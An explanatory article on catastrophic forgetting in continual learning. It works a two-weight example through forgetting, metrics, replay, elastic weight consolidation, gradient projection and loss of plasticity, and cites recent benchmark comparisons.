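# Continual learning without forgetting: one network that keeps learning, or a growing library of stored models

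## Continual learning, forgetting and how both are measured

Continual learning is the training of a machine-learning model on tasks that arrive one after another. The model has to keep what it learned from earlier tasks and, ideally, build on it. A task is one block of training data with its own inputs and desired outputs, which the model learns before the next block arrives. Humans routinely learn this way, but training an artificial neural network on a new task tends to destroy its performance on the old ones, sometimes within a few passes through the new data. Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting.

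Forgetting makes it expensive to keep a trained network up to date. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a company that has paid for a long training run cannot simply train the finished network on new data alone. Companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. If continual learning worked well, they could pay mostly for training on the new data.

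### How training on one task overwrites another

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input and multiplies and adds them using the weights to produce an output. Training means finding good weights. For each training example, a loss measures how far the output is from the target, for instance as the squared difference. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times.

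Nothing in this procedure protects earlier tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the classical aim as a low total loss, after task k, over all k tasks so far. But the data for the earlier tasks are mostly or entirely gone, so the only gradient available is the one for task k, which contains no term for the earlier tasks.

A model with only two weights can show forgetting. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Task A is a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach (1, 1), where the prediction is 2. Task B is a single example with input (1, 0) and target 3, for which the model currently predicts 1. Because the second input is zero, training on task B leaves w₂ unchanged and raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The model now fits task B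 exactly, but its prediction for task A has changed from 2 to 3 + 1 = 4.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks. The weights (3, −1) give 3 − 1 = 2 on task A and 3 on task B, and gradient descent on both examples at once finds exactly those weights. Training on the data of all tasks together is called joint training, and it is the usual standard of comparison in this field because it shows what the same network can do with all the data available. Full-size networks that forget the first of two tasks when trained on them in sequence can often learn both from interleaved examples, so van de Ven and colleagues conclude that a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

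Why does training stop at (3, 1), then, and not go on to (3, −1)? Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, work this out for linear models that have more weights than any one task pins down. Gradient descent, run until it settles, lands on whichever solution lies nearest to its starting point. For a task with one example x and target y the whole of training collapses into one step:

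new weights = old weights + (y − old prediction) · x / |x|²

For task B that gives (1, 1) + (3 − 1) · (1, 0) / 1 = (3, 1). Every pair of the form (3, w₂) solves task B, and (3, 1) is the closest of these to (1, 1). The pair that also solves task A is two units from (3, 1), but task B's data provide no reason to choose it.

The amount of forgetting depends on the angles between the tasks' inputs. Evron and colleagues prove that if a single set of weights can solve both of two tasks, training on the second causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the targets, exactly when every angle between their inputs is either 0 or 90 degrees. Suppose task B's input in the example were (1, −1), which is at 90 degrees to task A's input of (1, 1), and the target were still 3. Training would then move the weights to (2.5, −0.5), and task A's answer would still be 2. The original inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 0),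 are at 45 degrees, the angle that causes the most forgetting after a single pass through both tasks. Forgetting therefore comes from partial overlap between inputs, and not from inputs that line up completely or have nothing in common. But partly overlapping tasks are also the ones where one would hope earlier learning would help.

Repeating the tasks gradually repairs the damage. Training on task A again moves the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 0), and training on task B again moves them to (3, 0), which improves task A's answer from 4 to 3. The next round brings it to 2.5. The error halves each round as the weights approach (3, −1). According to Evron and colleagues, forgetting in this class of models always fades when the tasks repeat in a cycle, but it can become almost total over a long sequence with no repeats. Repetition also changes the effect of task similarity. After many rounds, forgetting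 is worst for nearly parallel tasks because each round corrects so little.

These theorems are about linear models, and deep networks are less orderly. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the early work, describes "weight cliffs", regions where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts what the network learned before.

### The arithmetic experiment of 1989

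Neural network researchers in the 1980s expected new learning to interfere somewhat with old learning, but many thought the effect would be mild. One hypothesis, which van de Ven and colleagues trace to Hinton and co-workers in 1986, was that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple addition problems, and their result gave the phenomenon its name, catastrophic interference.

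The network in Hetherington and Seidenberg's (1989) *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded each of the two digits in a sum, and four coded the operation. The output units coded the tens and ones digits of the answer. Each digit activated three neighbouring units, so the codes for 1 and 2 partially overlapped, sharing two of their three units.

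McCloskey and Cohen first trained a network on the 17 "ones facts", from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it had learned them all. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos facts" and kept testing it on the ones. By French's account, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos. It was 1% after ten trials and zero after 15. People forget more gradually, as in a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood in which they learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then had to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to that one, it again forgot the old pairs abruptly.

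Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the result was real but that too much had been read into it. They rebuilt the network, with 16 problems in each set, and found the same forgetting. The average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones, and accuracy rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. It relearned the ones faster than it learned a comparable new set of threes, so some of the earlier learning had evidently remained in the weights. Finally, they introduced new problems gradually while phasing out the old. The network then still got 91% of the ones right 35 passes after it had last practised them.

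Their objection was that nobody teaches children arithmetic in separate blocks without returning to old problems. That seems fair as an account of human learning, but engineers often can't mix old problems into training because the old data are private, deleted or too large to run through again. The finding about relearning has held up only in part, as French notes that some later cases of forgetting were not this shallow. It is still a reason to interpret every measure of forgetting with caution, because a low score on an old task means that the network no longer gives the right answers, but the weights may still hold much of what produced them.

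### Putting numbers on it

Plasticity, a network's ability to learn something new, competes with stability, its ability to keep what it has learned. In the two-weight model, freezing both weights after task A gives perfect stability, but the answer to task B then stays at 1 when it should be 3. Leaving both weights free gives perfect plasticity but ruins task A. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two failures. In an extreme example from Van de Ven and colleagues, a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same 50% average as a model with the reverse scores.

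Most papers therefore report several measures, most of which are calculated from a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. The table records the model's accuracy on every task after it trains on each one, and R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The figures below are invented. They cover three tasks in which the model must choose between two answers, so guessing scores 50%.

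| Accuracy, % | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training on task 1 | 80 | 58 | 52 |
| After training on task 2 | 85 | 90 | 54 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 88 |
| Separate model for each task | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Joint training on all three | 86 | 91 | 93 |

With T tasks, average accuracy is the mean of the scores after the last one:

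average accuracy = [R(T, 1) + … + R(T, T)] / T = (60 + 75 + 88) / 3 = 74.3

Joint training averages 90 here, so learning in sequence has cost about 16 points.

Backward transfer is the change on an earlier task that later training brings about. One takes the final score on each task except the last, subtracts the score from just after the model learned that task, and averages:

backward transfer = mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) for j < T = [(60 − 80) + (75 − 90)] / 2 = −17.5

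A negative value means forgetting. A positive one would mean that later tasks had improved the earlier ones, as happened for a while to task 1 in the table, which rose from 80 to 85 when the model learned task 2. Backward transfer misses that rise, and so it understates how far task 1 fell afterwards. For this reason Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best score the model ever had on the task:

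forgetting = mean of [best earlier R(i, j) − R(T, j)] for j < T = [(85 − 60) + (90 − 75)] / 2 = 20

Forward transfer is the gain on a new task that comes from having learned earlier ones. The natural comparison is with a model that has seen only the new task, and *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines it that way. With S(j) for the score of the separate model:

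forward transfer = mean of R(j, j) − S(j) for j > 1 = [(90 − 84) + (88 − 90)] / 2 = 2

The average again hides a difference between tasks, because task 2 gained six points from earlier learning while task 3 lost two. For comparison, the method in that 2020 paper gained 6.1 points on a standard image benchmark, and one of the two competing methods gained 0.17.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "forward transfer" for a different quantity. They test the model on each task before it has trained on that task and subtract the score of an untrained network. The average here is [(58 − 50) + (54 − 50)] / 2 = 6. This measures whether earlier learning already solves part of the new task, not whether it makes the task easier to learn, so forward-transfer figures from different papers may not be comparable. Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, which is how far the model's score on the newest task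 falls below that of a model with access to all the data so far. For task 3 it is 93 − 88 = 5 points.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato got worse figures than the invented ones when they trained an ordinary network on 20 tasks, each made up of 1,000 images of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. With one pass through each task, average accuracy at the end was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes per task, accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points. Extra passes helped when the same network was given the images from all the tasks in shuffled order, raising accuracy from 83% with one pass to 89% with five.

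### What the model knows about the task at test time

All of these measures depend on how the model is tested. Suppose the ten handwritten digits arrive as five tasks of two digits each, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three ways of testing a model on such a sequence.

In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task identity, a label for the task each input belongs to, so it only has to distinguish 0 from 1, or 2 from 3. In domain-incremental learning, the model gets no label, but every task has the same possible outputs, such as even or odd for a digit, and only the inputs change. The two-weight model is of this sort, since it applies one formula to every input. Driving in sunshine and then in snow is a practical example. In class-incremental learning, the model also gets no label,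 and it must identify which of all ten digits the input shows.

The three versions differ greatly in difficulty. A network with no protection against forgetting averaged 84% when it received the task identity, 60% on the domain-incremental version and 20% on the class-incremental one. A network would score 20% if it got the two most recent digits right and all the others wrong. Joint training reached between 98% and 100% on all three versions. On a harder class-incremental benchmark, with 100 kinds of object split into ten tasks, the unprotected network scored 8% and joint training scored 50%.

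Class-incremental learning is the hardest because the network must distinguish between classes that it never sees together in training. It sees no 1s while it learns to tell 2 from 3, so it never learns to tell a 1 from a 2. Each example in the current block also pushes the network towards answers from the current pair and away from every other digit. A model could first identify which task an input comes from and then solve that task, but identifying the task is often harder than solving it. Chaudhry and colleagues regard tests that supply the task identity as unrealistic for much the same reason, and they note that if every task held only one class, the task label would be the answer.

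Forgetting is easy to avoid in task-incremental learning, because the task label is given and one can keep a separate network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that comparing a method only with an unprotected network is therefore too weak a test. In their own comparison, they divided a fixed number of weights among small separate networks, one per task, and these outperformed most of the specialised methods. On the benchmark with 100 kinds of object, the small networks reached 77% accuracy, within two percentage points of joint training.

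The five digit tasks have clear boundaries between them. In practice, data often change gradually from one kind to another, and old kinds come back. Some researchers call learning from such streams task-free continual learning. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the three settings still apply to these streams, because they depend on what information the model is given at test time and what it must infer, however gradually the training data change.

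### Base models, adapters and LoRA

Much current work starts from a base model, a large network that has already had long general training (pretraining), such as a language model with billions of weights that has learned to continue text. Training all of those weights on a new task risks overwriting what the network has learned. An alternative is to freeze them and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for that task. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a widely used kind of adapter. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W in the base model with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is a small number. Training changes A and B but not W. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% of that.

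Because W never changes, removing BA restores the base model exactly. In the two-weight model, we can freeze (1, 1) as the base and store the correction (2, 0) for task B. The model then outputs 3 on task B with the correction on, and 2 on task A with it off. The system still needs a way to choose when to switch the correction on. The protection comes from freezing, since a single adapter trained on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier, just as a whole network can. Some recent systems leave the weights unchanged and keep what they learn in written memories or stored skills, which Hou and colleagues also count as continual learning.

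Two tests apply to any design. The first is whether the system keeps its old abilities, so that backward transfer stays near or above zero. The second is whether those abilities help it learn new ones with less than proportional increases in training data, computation, storage and the resources needed to run the result. If the tenth task takes as much of each as the first did, and the system performs it no better than a model trained on that task alone, then learning the first nine didn't help.

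A system can pass the first test and fail the second. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried 20 separate small networks, one per angle. These forgot nothing but reached only 67% accuracy after five passes, against 89% for one network trained on the shuffled data. Some of the gap may be due to size, because each small network had a twentieth of the hidden units. But each also trained on only its own 1,000 images, even though all 20 tasks used the same ten digits.

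## Preventing forgetting inside one network

A single network can reuse what its tasks have in common if training on a new task includes some substitute for the missing gradient from the old ones. To provide this substitute, the main methods store old examples, an estimate of how much each weight matters to the old tasks, the old network's answers, or a list of directions in which the weights must not move.

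The two-weight model is small enough to work through with each of these methods. After task A (input (1, 1), target 2), its weights are (1, 1). Training on task B (input (1, 0), target 3) should move them to (3, −1), which solves both tasks, rather than to (3, 1), which solves only task B. The loss below is half the squared error, which simplifies the algebra.

### Replay

Replay means keeping some old examples and mixing them into the training on the new task. Van de Ven and colleagues, who call it perhaps the most widely used approach, write the loss as a sum:

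total loss = loss on the current data + loss on the replayed data

With task A's example in the store, the two-weight model minimises

½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

Both terms are zero at (3, −1), and gradient descent ends there. Replay is the same as joint training here because task A has only one example. A real store might hold a few hundred examples out of many thousands. The second term then only approximates the loss on the old task, and the network may fit the stored examples but forget the rest.

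Replay also takes computing time because the network keeps training on old data, though it doesn't have to retrain on all of it. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that learning something usually takes more training than retaining it, so a small amount of replay can be enough. They also mention a suggestion from cognitive science that the network needs to replay only old data similar to the new data. This fits the linear theory, in which tasks with inputs at right angles don't interfere.

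When the old data can't be kept, for instance because of privacy rules, a second network can learn to generate imitations of it. Such generators are hard to train well on complex data, and harder still if they too must learn tasks one after another.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a method that keeps no old examples once a task is over. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) ties each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

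loss(w) = loss on task B + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of task A, Fᵢ is its importance to task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. EWC therefore stores two extra numbers per weight, however many examples task A had. When training on a third task, one can add a second penalty for task B, or merge the two penalties into one, since a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic.

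The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given the data from both tasks, the log-probability of a set of weights is, up to a constant,

log p(data B | w) + log p(w | data A)

The first term is minus the loss on task B. The second contains all the information from task A, but it is far too complicated to store for a real network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's old value and narrower for more important weights.

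They take the importances from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) defines it as the squared derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged first over answers drawn from the trained network's own predictions for each old input, and then over the old inputs. Papers compute or approximate these two averages in different ways, so two sets of results for "EWC" may come from different penalties.

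The Fisher information is really a matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights. For a linear model with unit noise around its prediction, a single example with input x gives the matrix xxᵀ. Task A's input of (1, 1) gives a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in every position. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the two weights since task A, the penalty with the full matrix is

(λ/2)(d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + d₂²) = (λ/2)(d₁ + d₂)²

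This penalty is zero whenever one weight rises by as much as the other falls. EWC with the full matrix therefore raises w₁ to 3 and lowers w₂ to −1 for any positive λ.

But a network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, the entries that pair each weight with itself, so the penalty in the example becomes (λ/2)(d₁² + d₂²). Now w₂ stays at 1, while w₁ settles at (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the weights settle at (2, 1), and the model outputs 3 on task A instead of 2, and 2 on task B instead of 3.

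Changing the penalty strength λ doesn't help, because the error on task A is 2/(1 + λ) and the error on task B is 2λ/(1 + λ), so the two always add up to 2. The diagonal captures that each weight matters on its own, but not that the weights can compensate for each other. With λ = 1, it penalizes the harmless move from (1, 1) to (3, −1) by 4, but the move to (3, 1), which ruins task A, by only 2.

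The approximation can be much cruder in real networks than in the two-weight example. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured how well the diagonal matches the full matrix, on a scale where 1 means that they are the same apart from size. The diagonal scored about 0.09, and a penalty that treated all weights alike scored 0.01. In the two-weight example the diagonal scores 0.71, and even that isn't good enough. EWC still reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training in the 2026 experiment, but only to a limited extent.

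Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a different fault in their own estimates of how important each weight is. They trained a network on one Atari game and then added noise to its weights. Noise confined to directions that the Fisher estimate marked as irrelevant hurt the score as much as noise spread according to the estimated importances, though it should have had no effect. So EWC can also leave weights free to change when it should protect them.

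EWC still worked well enough to attract a lot of attention. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels by a different fixed rule for each task. A penalty that restrained all weights equally protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned both tasks and further ones after them, and its error rate rose modestly. The researchers then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scored so that human-level play on every game would total 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, but agents with EWC learned to play several games. These agents had other help, including replay of recent experience and a few weights reserved for each game, and they still fell short of ten separate networks. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting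 in neural networks*, confirms the basic result on shuffled and rotated digits. EWC significantly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

The penalty strength is easy to set too low. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) tested two close relatives of EWC with a standard optimiser. The weights moved so little within a block of training that their squared changes were around a millionth. At a strength of about 1, which papers commonly quote for larger models, the penalty supplied less than 1% of the gradient, and both methods gave the same results as an unprotected network. A poor score for this kind of method may therefore come from a penalty that was too weak to have an effect.

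### Learning without forgetting

The weights matter only because of the answers they produce, so one can try to hold the answers in place instead. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, do this for image recognition. Their network has shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. Before training on a new task, they run all the new images through the old network and record the probabilities it assigns to the old tasks' labels. They then add an output layer for the new task and train that layer alone until it settles. Finally they train all the weights together on

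loss = λ · (mismatch with the recorded answers) + (error on the new labels)

plus a standard penalty on large weights. The recorded answers will often be wrong as descriptions of the new images, since a photograph of a kitchen may contain none of the animals that the old task was about. They are still a sample of what the old network computes.

Li and Hoiem soften both sets of probabilities before measuring the mismatch between them. They take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 1, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. This gives more weight to the smaller probabilities, which carry information about which labels the old network treats as similar. Other reasonable measures of the mismatch worked almost as well.

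The method needs no old data, only the old network's outputs on the new inputs. This is also a weakness, because the new inputs may be a poor sample of the old ones. The method does badly on the two-weight model, whose output for task B's input was 1 before training, while the new target for that input is 3. With equal weight on the two, the output settles halfway, at 2. Training doesn't change w₂, so the weights end at (2, 1), the same point where EWC with the diagonal stopped. If we could instead record the old output for task A's input, which was 2, the method would reach (3, −1).

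The comparison is a little unfair because Li and Hoiem designed their method for networks with separate outputs, but it shows why the choice of inputs matters. Van de Ven and colleagues call the inputs at which a method keeps the network's answers fixed "anchor points". They report that new inputs tend to work well as anchor points when the tasks have similar structure, such as when they all consist of natural photographs, but that this isn't guaranteed in general.

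Li and Hoiem found that their method greatly outperformed ordinary training on old tasks and often slightly outperformed it on new ones. A-LTM, a nearly identical method, was developed at about the same time, but its developers concluded that the old data has to be kept. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started from a network trained on a large dataset and added smaller tasks, while the A-LTM experiments went from small datasets to large ones. Li and Hoiem's order is closer to current practice with large pretrained networks, but it's also the easier case.

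### Gradient projection

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, leave the loss as it is and change the direction of each training step. After task A, they take some of its examples and compute the gradient of the network's output for each one. This is the direction in weight space that changes the answer fastest. A move at right angles to it leaves the answer unchanged, at least for small steps. They convert these gradients into a set of mutually perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. During task B they subtract from each new gradient g whatever part lies along them:

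g̃ = g − Σᵢ [(g · vᵢ) / (vᵢ · vᵢ)] vᵢ

In the two-weight model, the output gradient for task A is its input, (1, 1). Task B's gradient lies along (1, 0), and removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (½, −½). Now w₁ rises as fast as w₂ falls, so their sum, which is task A's output, stays at 2. Training ends at (3, −1).

The protection is exact here because the output gradient of a linear model doesn't depend on its weights. In a deep network it does, so the stored directions gradually go out of date as the weights change. Farajtabar and colleagues rely on the weights staying close to their earlier values, and they found that the method performed worse with large training steps. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method resists forgetting in an idealised setting where these gradients stay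 constant throughout training. Its experiments suggest that how much the gradients change matters in practice.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. Each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task for a small network with about 90,000 weights. This required about 18 million numbers per task, more than a hundred times as many as 200 digit images would take. For a model with billions of weights, 200 gradients would take as much space as 200 copies of the model. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023), a theoretical paper, also calls storing all of the gradients prohibitive in deep learning.

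Gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in 2017, stores examples instead. At each step it computes the gradient gₖ of the loss on the stored examples of every earlier task k, and checks that

g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every k

If the product is negative, the step would raise the loss on task k, so GEM replaces g with the nearest vector that satisfies all the conditions. Finding this vector is a small optimisation problem with one variable per earlier task. GEM allows the loss on an old task to fall, so later learning can improve earlier tasks, whereas orthogonal gradient descent tries to hold the old answers fixed.

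GEM doesn't protect an old task on the next step if the network fits that task perfectly, because the gradient of the task's loss is zero and imposes no restriction. In the two-weight model, this happens for task A at (1, 1). With a step size of 0.01, the first step takes the weights to (1.02, 1). Task A now has a small error whose gradient conflicts with task B's, so GEM then moves along (1, −1) until it reaches (3, −0.98). The final answer on task A is 2.02, which is close enough. Farajtabar and colleagues use gradients of the output instead, because the gradient of the loss carries little information about examples that the network already fits well.

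On the 20 rotated-digit tasks where separate networks reached 67%, GEM reached 89% with five passes through each task, matching joint training on shuffled data. Backward transfer was −2 points. With only one pass, GEM reached 86% and backward transfer was +5 points, so learning later rotations improved accuracy on earlier ones. EWC reached 55% with one pass and 61% with five. Farajtabar and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks with shuffled pixels. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 61% for ordinary training, 65% for EWC, 80% for orthogonal gradient descent, 86% for a variant of GEM and 93% for joint training. These are old results on easy images, and the ranking could change with better tuning, but they show that one network can share knowledge between tasks and keep most of it.

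### What a perfect learner would have to remember

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) give a general answer to how much a learner must store if it is never to forget anything. They first fix a standard of success, such as an average error below some tolerance. For each task, weights are acceptable if they meet this standard. A learner is optimal if, after each task in any permitted sequence, its weights are acceptable for all the tasks so far.

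In the two-weight model with no tolerance for error, the acceptable weights for task A form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. For task B they form the line w₁ = 3, and the two lines cross at (3, −1). If task B's target were 5 instead, they would cross at (5, −3). Any point on task A's line could be the only one that also solves the next task. To never fail, a learner must therefore in effect remember the whole line, because remembering only the point (1, 1) will make it fail on some future tasks.

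Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. More exactly, a learner has perfect memory if it stores enough information to reconstruct at least one member of every group of equivalent weights that earlier tasks haven't ruled out. Their theorem assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any such group. It also assumes that the set of weights the learner reconstructs contains only weights acceptable for all earlier tasks and never grows as tasks arrive. The first assumption matters most. If all future tasks share some known structure, a learner might not need perfect memory.

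A learner can remember a task perfectly without keeping all its data. In the linear example, the weights (1, 1) and the full importance matrix describe task A's line exactly, and they would take no more space if a million examples had produced it. Keeping only the diagonal fails because it replaces the line with circles around (1, 1). Knoblauch and colleagues use their result to explain why replay had outperformed weight penalties in earlier benchmarks. They argue that stored examples let a learner approximate the old set of acceptable weights, while a penalty assumes a shape for that set that is usually wrong. This seems right for the penalties people actually use, but it doesn't rule out penalties in general, since the full matrix does as well as replay in the linear example.

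Knoblauch and colleagues also conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. The proof assumes that the acceptable sets can be any polytope, a shape with flat sides. A perfect learner must find a point where these sets overlap, so it must be able to tell whether they overlap at all. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this check is hard even for linear models with a tolerance for error.

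That example is less convincing than the argument about memory, which is the more useful warning for anyone who designs these systems. For a linear model, each task is a list of linear inequalities. A learner that has stored them all can use linear programming to find weights that satisfy every one, and this is fast even in the worst case. The difficulty must therefore come from how the learner represents the sets, or from more complicated models. For neural networks, fitting even a single task is hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually works.

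### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still mostly favour replay. *Layers Matter* (2026) tested replay and EWC on a standard set of images of 100 kinds of object, split into tasks, with stores of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 images for replay. The largest store took up about as much space as the extra numbers that EWC keeps for a small network. On ResNets, a common family of deep image networks, replay won with every size of store. On the small network, every version of EWC beat replay at every store size, and EWC combined with 500 stored images beat replay alone with 6,200. The better method therefore depends on the network, and rankings from small networks, on which much of the early work relied, may not carry over to deep ones.

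Adding EWC to replay doesn't always help, either. In *Forget Less, Retain More* (2025), replay with a store of 500 images scored 21.6% on the 100 kinds of object, and adding EWC raised this to 24.2%. With 2,000 images the gain shrank to about one point. On a second, harder set of images, EWC lowered the score at every store size, for instance from 25.2% to 21.3% with 4,000 images. A method that stores the old network's outputs along with the examples, combining replay with the idea behind learning without forgetting, did much better, scoring 33.6% with 500 images and 51.9% with 2,000.

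For language models, *SuRe* (2025) also found that simple replay consistently beat EWC. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of that field, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rate replay's storage needs as high and those of penalties as low, and report that neither method slows down the finished model. Replay's main drawback is therefore the storage it needs, and how much that matters depends on what storage costs.

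### When storage is cheap and computing time is not

Most benchmarks let the learner store very little old data, commonly 20 images per class, or about 4% of the training data. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, think storage is the wrong thing to economise on. By their figures, renting a machine with eight A100 processors can cost over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte of data costs less than $25 a month. They ask what happens when a learner can keep much more of the old data but can't afford to retrain from scratch whenever new data arrives.

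Complicated methods lose most of their advantage over plain replay when more of the old data is stored. With 4% of it stored, replay averaged 48.6% accuracy on 100 kinds of object learned over ten tasks, compared with 66.2% for FOSTER, a method that temporarily doubles the size of the network. With 80% stored, replay reached 75.7% and FOSTER 77.3%, but FOSTER took four to five times as long to train. Two methods that correct the network's bias towards recent classes did better than replay with the small store but worse with the large one.

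Replay takes longer as the amount of stored data grows. Cho and colleagues also found a less obvious drawback when they compared replay, which continues from the old weights, with training a new network at each stage on the same stored and new data. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last row is their own method.

| Share of old data in the store | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
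| Replay from the old weights | 48.6 | 66.1 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Fresh network each time | 46.2 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2 | 67.3 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 77.7 |

The old weights help when the store of old data is small, because they preserve knowledge that the store lacks, but with a large store a fresh network does better by about three points. Cho and colleagues conclude that the main problem has then shifted from stability to plasticity. They conjecture that old data come to dominate the training mix, so the network keeps reusing what it has and changes less for the new task.

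They also report that accuracy on new tasks falls as the store grows. This is weaker evidence, because a network with a small store tends to predict the newest classes too often, which inflates its accuracy on them. The comparison with a fresh network avoids this problem because both networks train on the same data.

The proposed remedy, Weight Space Consolidation, needs little more computation than replay. After a short period of training on the new task, it ranks the weights by the strength and consistency of their gradients. It leaves the top 20% alone and partly resets the rest, moving them halfway back to their values before the task. Then it continues training and keeps a running average of the weights, which becomes the final network. In a test with 200 stored images per class, the full method scored 73.6%, compared with 72.3% without the reset and 70.8% without the averaging. The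 averaging evidently contributes more than the reset, which is meant to restore plasticity.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can lose the ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it forgets old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that separate this failure from forgetting. In one, a network learns to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses, then repeats this with thousands of other pairs. The researchers test it only on the current pair. Since the tasks don't get harder on average, a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning.

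Networks that had scored up to 88% on early pairs did little better than a simple linear model by the 2,000th pair, and some did worse. Performance fell across many designs and settings, though a severe drop came sooner in some. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout (switching off random units during training), made the decline worse.

In the second experiment, a network started with five classes of object and received five more at a time, training on all the data so far at each stage. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so earlier learning was helping. After 40 classes it did worse, and at 100 classes it was 5% less accurate than the network trained from scratch. Replaying all the old data protects against forgetting as well as any method does, but it did not prevent this decline.

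The two-weight model can't fail in this way, because a single corrective step from any starting point is enough to fit a new example. In deep networks, the problem seems to come from the hidden units between input and output. Dohare and colleagues found that many units became dormant, others grew similar to one another, and weights tended to grow large. In common designs, a unit that outputs zero for every input also receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it.

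Continual backpropagation, their remedy, keeps replacing the least useful units with new ones. It estimates the usefulness u of each hidden unit with a running average:

new u = 0.99 · old u + 0.01 · |output of the unit| · (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer hardly uses its output. Every so often the method picks the unit with the lowest score in each layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Because its outgoing weights are zero, the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already computes, but it also starts with a score of zero, so the method protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 classes, the method replaced about one of the last hidden layer's 512 units every 200 steps.

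That removed the deficit entirely, and the network finished with 76.1% accuracy on all 100 classes. Continual backpropagation also did best on the sequence of pairs, although just penalising large weights prevented the decline too. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent needs a continuing source of random variation for a network to keep learning indefinitely. The penalty's success suggests that this conclusion may be too strong, at least for some problems.

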